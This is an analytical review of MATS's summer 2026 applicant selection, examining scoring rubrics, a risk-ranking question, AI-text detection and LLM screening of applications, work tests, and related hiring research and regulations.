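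Another 14 people advanced because they had scored in the top 10% on the coding assessment, and streams ranked five of them (36%). The analysis describes this as clear value because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. That comparison is doubtful because the 14 low scorers had an average composite of 0.06 out of 4. They can hardly have advanced on their scores, and missing grades are a more likely explanation. The coding group averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone at the mentor stage. Its 36% ranking rate is higher than the overall rate of 19%, but the confidence interval runs from 16% to 61%, which includes the overall rate.

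The third group had trained in a separate process run by one stream. Streams ranked eight of the 14 who had failed central review, which the analysis attributes mostly to that separate process. This result shows that a mentor with more information can reach a different decision than the composite score would give, but not which decision is right.

None of this shows how many good applicants the cutoff removed. The analysis counts 892 other Empirical applicants whom central review rejected. No stream ranked any of them, but mentors did not get to review their applications in the normal way. If streams would have ranked even 3% of them, that would be about 27 people. MATS could estimate the number by sending mentors a random sample of rejected applications without telling them that the applicants had been rejected.

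### The policy rubric

A separate rubric for policy and technical governance applicants replaces technical execution with analytical communication and applies two relevance multipliers to research skills, one for policy and one for technical work. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.71 for 445 Policy & Strategy applicants and 0.75 for 373 Technical Governance applicants. Streams ranked only 30 of the first group and 25 of the second, so both figures are imprecise. Both also cover every applicant in the track, so using the score to screen out applicants would inflate them, as it does the 0.82 for the Empirical track.

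The research-skills grade seems to contain most of the useful information. On its own, it has an AUC of 0.79 among 423 policy and governance applicants, compared with 0.66 for analytical communication and 0.61 for soft skills. The text describes research skills and analytical communication as similar, but their confidence intervals barely overlap.

A separate writing test had an AUC of 0.53 among the 82 people who completed it, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.69, so the test could be useless or moderately useful. The page notes that streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with a research-skills grade of 2 or lower, and takes this as a sign that good writing did not make up for a low grade. However, it does not state how many of the 91 had their writing read by a mentor.

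### Ranking the risks of AI

The summer 2026 form also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the streams' decisions across all tracks.

| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
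| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The increase is steady, and the question takes little time to answer or grade. The question's AUC is 0.65 in the whole pool and 0.61 among Empirical applicants who reached mentors. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that adding the question to the composite raises the AUC for those Empirical applicants by 0.028, though the confidence interval includes zero.

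It is less clear what the question measures. The analysis treats it as a sign that people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons", but applicants give only an order and don't explain it. The score measures how closely they agree with whoever wrote the reference order. They could agree because they have good judgment, because a course taught them the same arguments, or because they already shared the program's outlook. An applicant who thought carefully but reached an unusual conclusion would score badly.

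Prior exposure to AI safety is a strong candidate. MATS says that applicants need no AI safety experience, but its call for summer 2026 applications describes the ideal applicant as knowing the field about as well as someone who has completed a BlueDot course. MATS also advises applicants to be familiar with models of AI risk. Someone with this background would probably know roughly what order MATS had in mind.

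The other engagement questions give mixed evidence. The number of types of AI safety activity that applicants reported hardly predicts ranking (AUC 0.53), but this measure is crude because one serious research program counts for less than three brief activities. Length of involvement predicts ranking better, with an AUC of 0.60 among the 1,235 applicants with usable answers. The text describes this as close to chance, but it is not far below the 0.65 for the risk-ranking question, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

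MATS could separate exposure from the other explanations by comparing applicants with similar experience. If those who agreed more with the reference order still did better, exposure would not fully explain the difference. Separating judgment from agreement is harder, because the mentors who decide whom to rank probably share many of the program's views. MATS could come closer to testing judgment by asking applicants to defend their order and grading the argument regardless of the order they chose.

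As it stands, the question seems better used as a small part of a wider assessment than as a cutoff. Rejecting the lowest fifth would have saved MATS from considering 449 people further, but it would also have removed about 17 of the 188 ranked applicants in the table. A cutoff would also encourage future applicants to find out the expected order and copy it, which they could do without using judgment or agreeing with it.

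## Applications written and screened by language models

### How many applicants use them

MATS ran the written answers in its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Pangram scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated). *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a page of the unsigned analysis, counts an answer as flagged if it scores 0.9 or above. It reports that 772 (37%) of the 2,104 applicants with text to analyze had at least one flagged answer.

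The 772 includes every applicant with at least one flagged answer. Pangram flagged about 1,400 of roughly 5,000 answers, or 28%. The rate varied widely by question: 7% and 12% for the two writing samples, between 33% and 44% for the Empirical and Policy & Strategy questions, and about 51% for Technical Governance. The writing samples probably had low rates because many applicants submit something they wrote earlier for another purpose.

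Applicants to other selective programs have also used language models. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) used Pangram on applications to a teaching fellowship in Ghana in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and found at least one model-written essay in 60% of them. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) used a different detector, GPTZero, on essays sent to a US medical school. GPTZero rated 12.3% of personal statements from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, although every applicant had certified that their essays were not the product of AI. The detectors and cutoffs differ, so these figures don't show which group of applicants used models most.

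### Why flagged applicants did worse

MATS applicants ranked AI risks and explained their top three choices. Pangram analyzed this explanation for more applicants than any other answer. The agreement score for the question used only the order of the risks. Streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 people with a flagged explanation and 9.7% of the 1,546 people whose explanation scored 0. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that anybody penalized applicants for using AI.

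Applicants who use a language model can be ranked less often than those who don't, even if reviewers don't penalize answers for seeming model-written. Suppose 2,000 people apply, half of them experienced researchers, and streams rank 14% of the experienced half and 3% of the rest without knowing who used a model. If 10% of the experienced applicants and 40% of the others used one, streams would rank 26 of the 500 users (5.2%) and 144 of the 1,500 non-users (9.6%), which are almost exactly the rates at MATS.

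Experience is only one possible explanation for the gap. Applicants who use a model may care less about this particular program, or the model's answers may be worse. The mix of tracks may also contribute a little, since the governance questions had the most flagged answers and streams ranked a slightly smaller share of applicants in the governance tracks. But a model's polish could also have narrowed the gap by raising some weak applicants' grades.

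The page states that it can't distinguish a penalty from weaker text, yet it recommends building on "the current implicit penalty" as if one had been established. Among Empirical applicants who had reached mentors, the AI score hardly predicted ranking (AUC 0.55, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.59). MATS could test for a penalty directly by giving reviewers the same answers and showing the detector's score to a random half of the reviewers.

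If MATS had disqualified everyone with a flagged explanation, it would have lost about 22 of the 172 ranked applicants in this comparison.

### How accurate detectors are

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of model-written texts that it misses. Raising the cutoff for a flag lowers the first rate and raises the second, so an accuracy claim means little unless it gives both rates at a stated cutoff.

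Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured both for four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper. They took 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, résumés and novel excerpts. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, matched in length and content. The table gives the results at a cutoff of 0.9, with ranges across the four language models.

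| Detector | Human text flagged | Model text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.6–3.8% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 4–42% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3.0% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 90% | 1.5–4.6% |

RoBERTa missed little because it flagged nearly everything, which is why neither column is informative alone.

Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, which would mean seven or so wrong flags in a pool of 5,000 answers like MATS's.

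An applicant accused of using AI would want to know the share of flags that are wrong, which falls as model-written text becomes more common. For example, a detector might catch all model-written text and wrongly flag 2% of human-written text. If models wrote 20 of 1,000 answers, it would flag those 20 and about 20 human-written ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. If models wrote 300, it would flag those 300 and about 14 human-written ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be wrong.

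Some applicants try to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas also passed the model-written texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to look human-written. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

These are good results for Pangram, and Jabarian and Imas report no financial interest in it. But they tested it on models from 2025 or earlier, and applicants in 2026 had newer ones. They expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular audits. They also didn't test application essays, and the medical school study suggests that this can matter. GPTZero rated 2.7% of the personal statements from 2021–22 as more likely than not to involve AI, even though applicants wrote them before ChatGPT existed. That is almost four times GPTZero's false positive rate in the Chicago benchmark, although the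 two papers define a flag differently.

### Non-native writers and edited text

AI safety programs recruit worldwide, so errors that mainly affect people writing in a second language would be a serious problem. The evidence is limited but fairly reassuring about Pangram.

Awuah and colleagues tested the detector on essays that applicants to the Ghanaian fellowship had written in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About 96% of the essays received an estimated probability of AI authorship below 0.01, and none scored above 0.44, so no reasonable cutoff would have flagged any of them. The test included many people whose first language is not English, since every 2023 applicant with a mother tongue on record named a Ghanaian language. But the applicants were university students or graduates in a country where universities teach in English, so the result may not apply to people who rarely write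 in English.

In the 2023–24 medical school essays, applicants who were not US citizens scored about nine points lower than citizens on GPTZero's 100-point scale for human authorship, after adjusting for age, grades and other factors. The difference was no longer statistically significant when only applicants who had submitted all three essays were included. Non-citizens may have used AI more, perhaps to correct their English, or GPTZero may mistake their style for AI writing. Comparing the two groups' essays from before ChatGPT would help distinguish these explanations. The medical school study advises against using AI detection on individual applications.

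Edited text is a harder problem, because the benchmark compares text written entirely by humans with text written entirely by models. Many applicants write a draft and have a model correct the grammar or rephrase it. Jabarian and Imas raise this case but don't test it. MATS warns on its page that Pangram may flag non-native writers who used ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing.

Whether such a flag is an error depends on the program's rule. Flagging a heavily rephrased essay is correct if the program bans all AI writing, but if it allows editing, the applicant did nothing wrong. A program that allows editing therefore can't use the error rates in the table as its own.

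### Screening by language models

A language model screened and graded MATS's summer 2026 applications. It also compared applicants with particular streams and labeled each pairing "strong advance", "lean advance", "lean reject" or "strong reject". Streams could see these labels but made their own decisions.

Another page of the unsigned analysis, *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream they had applied to.

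| Recommendation | Pairings | Ranked by the stream | Ranking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean or strong reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |
| All | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

The page emphasizes that the model recommended advancing 251 of the 257 pairings that streams later ranked (97.7%). The model also recommended advancing 91.2% of all pairings, so advancing the same number at random would have caught about 234 of the ranked ones. The model caught 17 more than that, which is better than chance, but not by much.

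The claim that the model's rejections were "highly accurate" has the same weakness. Streams left 99.3% of the pairings it rejected unranked, but they also left 97.2% of all pairings unranked, so rejecting pairings at random would have been right about 97% of the time.

The distinction between strong and weak recommendations is more useful. Streams ranked strong advances almost three times as often as weak advances, and strong advances make up under a quarter of pairings but nearly half of rankings. Treating the four labels as a scale gives an AUC of about 0.64, compared with 0.68 for the composite score among Empirical applicants at the mentor stage. A mentor short of time could reasonably read the strong advances first, but reading only those would miss more than half of the people streams ranked.

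Even the 0.64 figure may overstate the model's performance, because mentors saw its labels before deciding and may have followed them. But the comparison includes only applicants who reached mentors, and this range restriction lowers the figure. No mentor considered the 212 people rejected at the first screen, so the data can't show whether those rejections were right.

### A field experiment on automated screening

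Agreement with mentors is a limited test because mentors can be wrong. A better test is to have a model and human reviewers each choose candidates, then see how those candidates do. Awuah and colleagues did this in Ghana, in a study hosted by the research center J-PAL.

The nonprofit in the study recruits graduates to teach in rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions, each graded from 1 to 5, and those with at least 18 points in total advance to an in-person assessment day. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In the first, only human evaluators graded the essays. In the second, evaluators entered a grade, saw the grade suggested by the language model GPT-4, and could then change their own. In the third, only GPT-4's grade counted. GPT-4 received the grading criteria but no sample essays. The staff who ran the assessment day had not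 graded the essays and did not know which group a candidate came from.

| Who decided | Advanced | Received an offer | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Humans shown GPT-4's grade | 66% | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-4 alone | 93% | 39% | 26% |

After statistical adjustments, full automation raised the hiring rate by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. The confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 19 points.

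Much of the gain came from GPT-4 giving higher grades than the humans did. It advanced 93% of its applicants to the assessment day, where about three quarters of those who attended got an offer. In the human group, about 35% of the people who advanced got an offer. At that rate, 32% of GPT-4's applicants would have received one. By this rough calculation, advancing more people explains over half of the rise from 21% to 39%.

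GPT-4 also seems to have ranked applicants better. Among roughly the top 50 applicants by essay score in each group, 32% of those graded by humans received an offer, and the rate was 17 percentage points higher for those graded by GPT-4. GPT-4's grades predicted performance on the assessment day better than the evaluators' initial grades did. One reason may be that GPT-4 graded more consistently. It gave an essay the same grade again in almost 80% of cases, while two humans grading the same essay agreed only 44% of the time.

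Evaluators could override GPT-4's grades, and when their first grade differed from the model's, their final grade still differed 81% of the time. They were much more willing to lower a grade toward the model's than to raise one. Grading took 13–17% longer with GPT-4's help, and the small increases in offers and hires could easily be due to chance.

The 73% figure is a poor guide to what an AI safety program would gain from automation. The Ghanaian nonprofit leaves positions empty if it finds too few good candidates, so interviewing more people leads to more hires. A fellowship with 120 places and 2,200 applicants fills every place anyway, and its mentors can't interview 93% of the pool. It would benefit only from the better ranking. The study also ends at hiring, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's candidates became better teachers.

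Grades also depend on which model does the grading. When other models regraded essays, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed on 59% of grades, and Gemini's average was 3.1 compared with GPT-4's 3.7. A cutoff of 18 points over six questions requires an average of 3, so a program that switched from GPT-4 to Gemini without changing its cutoff could turn a lenient screen into a strict one.

### What a written answer still reveals

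Before chatbots, a good essay took hours to write, so it showed some motivation as well as ability. That evidence is weaker when a model can write the essay in seconds, and Awuah and colleagues warn that it could disappear altogether.

Their results suggest it had weakened by 2023 but not disappeared. Model-written essays were 11% longer than the others and 55% less likely to include specific details, such as the applicant's university. Humans still graded them about 10% higher, and GPT-4 about 13% higher. In the group graded only by humans, however, people with entirely model-written applications received offers about as often as everyone else. GPT-4's grades predicted who did well in person, so the essays must have retained some information.

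The effect probably depends on what the model contributes. If every applicant used a model only to fix grammar, grades might become more informative, because they would no longer reward fluent English. Awuah and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI help made applications clearer, which made their quality easier for recruiters to judge. Grades are less informative when the model supplies the ideas, or when some applicants use one and others don't.

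GPT-4 scored model-written essays above others by a wider margin than the human evaluators did, which raises the concern that models favor text written by models. The study doesn't establish this, because such essays may fit a rubric better and the evaluators may have marked them down for other reasons. The evaluators' margin was similar to GPT-4's at first and shrank as they read more applications, perhaps because they learned to recognize the style. To isolate a preference for model-written text, researchers would have to give a model the same content in a human's wording and in a model's.

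MATS's data show no obvious favoritism toward AI-written text. The language models that graded its applications gave people whose explanations were flagged as AI-written a lower average composite score (1.47) than people whose explanations were not flagged (1.69). But the composite also reflects research experience, which could hide a small preference for AI prose.

Skepticism about AI writing can also cost a program good people. The Ghanaian offer rates vary widely by who did the grading:

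| Who decided | Entirely model-written applications | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 20% | 21% |
| Humans shown GPT-4's grade | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43% | 37% |

The first and last rows each include only about 60 entirely model-written applications, but the gap between 16% and 43% is too large to be due to chance. Many people whom skeptical evaluators would have rejected did well on an assessment day that included problem solving, group work and a mock lesson. AI safety programs may have more reason to be skeptical, because research depends more on writing and independent reasoning than teaching does, but they would need a similar follow-up to know.

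### Programs' rules on AI use

For winter 2027, MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test permits it. MATS monitors for such use and may disqualify applicants. The unsigned analysis had recommended this kind of explicit policy on the grounds that it might deter AI use and be fairer.

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on job applicants' use of AI. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the company asked candidates not to use AI because it wanted to evaluate their unassisted communication skills. By July, Anthropic was telling applicants to write a first draft themselves and then refine it with its model Claude (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). Applicants still may not use Claude on take-home assessments unless the instructions allow it. This guidance is for job applicants and may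 not apply to Anthropic's fellowship.

SPAR's advice to applicants doesn't mention AI use. Each mentor judges applications by their own criteria, so an answer that one mentor accepts might put another off.

Research organizations outside AI safety have different rules. UCAR's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials*, from a US consortium for atmospheric research, allows applicants to use AI as they would a colleague or proofreader, but not to generate an entire response. UCAR may further review applications that seem mostly AI-generated. In Germany, RUB Research School's *Guidelines for the use of AI* (2026) allows funding applicants to use AI even for specific wording, but holds them responsible for the content. The Academy of Medical Sciences, a British research funder, may ask applicants to summarize their AI use, but does not show the summary to reviewers. It also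 tells reviewers not to use AI at all. MATS, by contrast, uses models to grade applications and requires applicants to write their applications themselves.

MATS's ban is clear, and MATS can probably use Pangram to enforce it against people who submit wholly generated answers. The ban is harder to enforce against someone who asks a model for ideas and then writes the answer alone, so it may favor a careful rule-breaker over an applicant who openly wanted help with grammar. A rule like Anthropic's allows editing with a model, but detectors are of little use in enforcing it, because no benchmark shows that they can distinguish a polished draft from a generated one. Under either rule, UCAR's approach of treating a flag as a reason to look closer seems safer than automatic rejection. A short conversation about the answer would often show whether the applicant understands it.

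### Legal duties in the EU and UK

Training programs that let software reject applicants may have legal duties in Europe. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One exception is explicit consent, but the person must still be able to obtain human review and contest the decision. A rejection that no human checks could fall under this article if losing the chance of a fellowship counts as a significant effect. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act allows most such decisions if organizations inform people and offer human review, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records.

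The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications or determines admission to education or vocational training, so a fellowship's screening software could qualify on either ground. Organizations that use such software will have to assign people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

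## Coding assessments and work tests

Written answers show how well applicants describe research, if they wrote the answers themselves, so many programs also ask applicants to do some of the work. The tests range from a 20-minute reasoning quiz to a 12-hour research project, and MATS has changed its tests in each of its last three rounds.

### What applicants do

A coding assessment is a timed programming exercise that software usually scores. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. From winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 it used the Industry Coding Assessment, a standard test from the company CodeSignal. For summer 2026 it switched to a custom CodeSignal exercise called "MATS Chatbot Service", according to the unsigned analysis.

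*Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026*, by an interview coach who writes as deepsunai, describes a similar screen that Anthropic uses for hiring. Candidates build one program, such as a small database, in stages, and see the requirements for each stage only after completing the previous one. This format favors candidates who write code that is easy to extend, but the time limit also gives an advantage to those who have practiced.

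MATS's research-taste test assesses applicants' judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In summer 2026, applicants read a scenario involving nanobots and evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Each received a score for each of two parts, a final score and a grade from "exceeds expectations" to "below expectations". *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by an applicant who joined the autumn 2026 program, describes a test that involved proposing hypotheses about a fictional AI-related scenario and deciding which follow-ups to prioritize. The applicant thought the main aim was to see who could reason well without being overconfident or giving weight to irrelevant information.

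Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a large MATS stream that sets its own five-hour research-engineering task. Its reviewers looked at all roughly 600 Empirical applicants at the mentor stage and sent the task to about 100 of them. They designed the task independently of MATS's scoring rubric.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, sets a much longer task. His field is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. For the program that began in January 2026, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. They could take as long as they liked to learn the field beforehand, and had up to two more hours to summarize what they found. Nanda looks for applicants who write clearly, choose good problems, have technical skill and are skeptical of their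 own results, and ideally he learns something new from the application.

About 32 people then enter a paid, five-week online phase. They spend three weeks part-time on preparation and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. About eight continue to the 12-week program, chosen largely on their work in the sprint. The sprint is effectively a second work test that shows how people collaborate and what they can learn in a month. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had started with little experience in interpretability.

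Governance programs tend to test writing, as MATS did in summer 2026, or general reasoning, as GovAI does.

### Whether the tests agree with mentors

*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, a page of the unsigned analysis, covers 393 Empirical applicants who took the taste test in summer 2026.

| Grade | People | Average score | Drew interest from a stream | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
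| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12.5% |

The final score's AUC for predicting who was ranked is 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.69), about the same as the composite score's 0.62 among the same people. That makes it useful but a poor basis for a strict cutoff. Rejecting everyone graded "near" or "below" would have removed 141 people, including 25 of the 103 whom streams ranked.

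The taste score has almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so it adds information that the composite lacks. Two unrelated scores with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.63 should reach about 0.68 together if both follow bell-shaped distributions, and the page on additional signals reports 0.67. The gain is therefore close to the most that two scores of this quality could produce, though the page describes it as insubstantial. The interval for the gain, -0.005 to 0.095, just includes zero.

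Mentors probably saw the grades, and part of the agreement may come from their following them.

Each stream also decided whether to use the test, so not all applicants took it. The takers had an average composite of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the 398 Empirical applicants at the same stage who did not take it, and streams ranked 26% of takers and 11% of the others. That difference can't be credited to the test, since the takers were already stronger on paper. The analysis's conclusion that this selection inflates the AUC is doubtful, because the AUC compares takers only with one another, and their composites are nearly unrelated to their taste scores. A more serious problem is that the scores may predict other streams' choices less well, since the streams that chose the test presumably care about taste.

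The coding assessment adds less to the composite, raising its AUC by only 0.01 in summer 2026. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.61 among that cohort's 676 Empirical applicants at the mentor stage. It predicted admission better in the three earlier cohorts, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78, but had little relation to mentors' later ratings of fellows. The analysis scored anyone caught cheating in those earlier cohorts as zero, so those AUCs may partly reflect MATS rejecting cheaters.

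Scores on the governance writing test hardly predicted which applicants streams ranked. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5) for the 16 ranked applicants and the 66 unranked ones, although the text below the table describes the ranked group as scoring "visibly higher".

### The five-hour engineering task

The engineering task was designed independently of MATS's scoring. According to the analysis, it is the cleanest test of the composite against an outside measure. The composite's correlation with scores on the task was close to zero (0.05 among 87 people).

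A sample this small can't detect a weak relationship. With 87 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Preselection makes detection harder still. If *r* is the correlation in the full pool and *u* is the spread of composite scores among the test-takers divided by the spread in the pool, the correlation among the test-takers will be roughly

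*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the correlation in the full pool is 0.4 and the test-takers' scores are half as spread out as the full pool's, the formula gives a correlation of 0.21 among the test-takers. This is inside the reported interval of -0.17 to 0.26. The result therefore rules out a strong relationship among these 87 people but is compatible with a useful one among everyone who applied.

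The composite shouldn't be expected to match an engineering test closely either, because machine-learning and software engineering together make up only 28% of it. The software engineering grade and the coding assessment each had a correlation of 0.15 with the task, but both intervals include zero.

Surprisingly, people with higher mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median on the task (AUC 0.34, with an interval entirely below 0.5). Selection could produce this result even if mathematics helps engineers, because applicants with modest engineering skills needed some other strength, such as mathematics, to get this far. The analysis also tested seven predictors, which makes it more likely that one would give an odd result by chance.

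The stream evidently weighted the task heavily. According to the engineering-task page, the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 points, while the 80 rejected after the task averaged 22.2. Yet at least one stream ranked 29% of those 80, or about 23 people. They may have been good researchers who were unsuited to this stream.

### What research on hiring adds

Industrial psychologists have studied similar tests for decades. They measure a method's validity as the correlation between applicants' or employees' results and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; journal publication 2022) recalculated the estimates the field had relied on since Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary. The last column below gives the validity that 90% of settings should exceed.

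| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers much the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, 0.42, which means they put about 64 of every 100 pairs of people in the right order, compared with 61 for work samples and 56 for unstructured interviews. But their validity varies a great deal, so a cautious program might prefer a work sample.

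Most of the revisions concern range restriction. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 60% of its original size, and researchers have to increase the observed correlation by about two thirds to compensate. But around 80% of validity studies test existing employees, whom the employer chose by some other method. Their scores usually keep at least 90% of the original spread, so the correlation needs a correction of less than 10%. Earlier reviews applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

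Sackett and colleagues made no such correction for work samples, because 53 of the 54 studies tested existing employees. The average observed correlation was 0.26. Correcting only for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.33.

Several critics dispute the revision. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that ability tests show similar observed validity in studies of applicants and of employees, which suggests similar range restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues respond in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that no employer had used the test to select anyone in a key dataset cited for this claim. They cite an older review in which the validity of ability tests was 0.34 among employees and 0.26 among applicants chosen partly by the test. Oh and colleagues object that restriction can be large among employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree,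 but think this requires an unusually selective employer whose hiring method closely resembles the test.

Researchers still disagree. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) attribute some overcorrection of ability tests to using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools. Several of the critics restated their case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

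The dispute matters less for a program like MATS, which uses its test scores to choose about one applicant in 18. Both sides expect heavy range restriction under those conditions, so low correlations among MATS fellows understate how well its tests predict performance, even if Sackett and colleagues are right about most employers.

The estimates also concern ordinary jobs, and work samples suit people who already have the relevant skills. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that ability tests have long been strong predictors of performance in training, though nobody had rechecked those estimates for the same overcorrection. This could be a reason to use a reasoning test for a fellowship that accepts beginners. The case is weaker for overall job performance, where a review of 113 studies from this century puts the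 validity of ability tests at only 0.23.

Work samples are not automatically fairer than other selection methods. On average, White test-takers score 0.67 standard deviations above Black test-takers on work samples, compared with 0.79 on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. How far these gaps carry over to a worldwide pool of AI researchers is unknown.

### Length, pay and dropping out

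Longer tests can sample more of the work, but they take more of applicants' time. The table covers tests at MATS, and pay is mentioned only for the last two.

| Test | Time | Who takes it | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test, winter 2027 | 20 minutes | All applicants | Not mentioned |
| Taste test, autumn 2026 | About 1.5 hours | Empirical applicants past the first stage | Not mentioned |
| Coding assessment, winter 2027 | 3–5 hours | Empirical applicants who advance to it | Not mentioned |
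| Engineering task, summer 2026 | 5 hours | About 100 people invited by one stream | Not mentioned |
| Nanda's research task, 2025 | About 12 hours | All of his applicants | Not mentioned |
| Nanda's exploration phase, 2025 | 5 weeks, partly full-time | About 32 people | Yes |
| MATS Residency work test | Not stated | Some shortlisted applicants | Yes |

The Residency is a separate program for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. According to MATS's announcement, shortlisted candidates either have an interview or complete a paid work test, depending on their track and research area.

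Paying applicants for a late test would be fairly cheap. MATS gives fellows $1,600 for a 40-hour week, or $40 an hour. At that rate, paying the 87 people who finished the engineering task would have cost $17,400, less than half of the $40,800 that Kidd gave as the cost of one more fellow. Anybody can attempt Nanda's initial task, however, and paying for 12 hours of work would cost $48,000 for every 100 applicants. It might also attract people with little interest in the fellowship.

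Nanda defends the length of his task as a way to find people who don't look impressive on paper, although he calls his judgments "super noisy". He also tries to make the work useful to applicants he rejects. Some have told him they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career, but people who resented the lost time had less reason to write to him.

There is little evidence on which applicants give up. According to the analysis, between 80 and 112 people were invited to the engineering task. If it was 112, 22% did not finish. Some may have found the task too hard, which is useful for the stream to know. Others may have had a job, a child or a better offer. Pay would help applicants who would otherwise lose income, but not those with no free time. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time even for his paid phase.

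### When a model can take the test

The 24 people flagged for misusing AI on the taste test averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the same as the average for those graded "exceeds expectations", so graders could not have separated the two groups by score. Without other evidence of misuse, a program would have counted these applicants among its best.

Streams ranked only three of the 24. According to the analysis, this was because mentors disregarded a high score when they saw evidence of cheating. That is plausible, but people who rely on a model may also have weaker applications, and mentors might have passed over them without knowing about the flag. Streams also took an interest in ten of the 24, which would be surprising if they had a firm rule against cheating. Nobody knows how many people used a model without being detected.

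CodeSignal (2026) reports that the rate of cheating and fraud attempts on its monitored coding tests rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The company sells the monitoring, and some of the increase may come from better detection. The figures also include plagiarism and people who had someone else take the test, so they don't measure AI use alone.

MATS bans applicants from using AI models unless a test permits them. The ban keeps the tests focused on each person's own ability, but it means applicants work under conditions they will rarely meet as researchers.

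Nanda, by contrast, strongly recommends that applicants use language models for code, writing or anything else, because he wants to see how well they will do with the tools they would have. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless model output. Allowing AI use removes the incentive to hide it, but it also makes a polished report less impressive, and more so as models improve. The grade therefore has to depend on what the model does not supply: the choice of question, the doubts about a surprising result and the decision to abandon a dead end. Applicants who can pay for better models may also gain an advantage.

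MATS's autumn 2026 coding test gave applicants an AI assistant and focused on writing good evaluations of a language model's output. Supplying the assistant makes conditions more equal for applicants, but one applicant found it "frustratingly stupid" and the instructions confusing, so the score probably reflected patience with an unfamiliar tool as well as skill.

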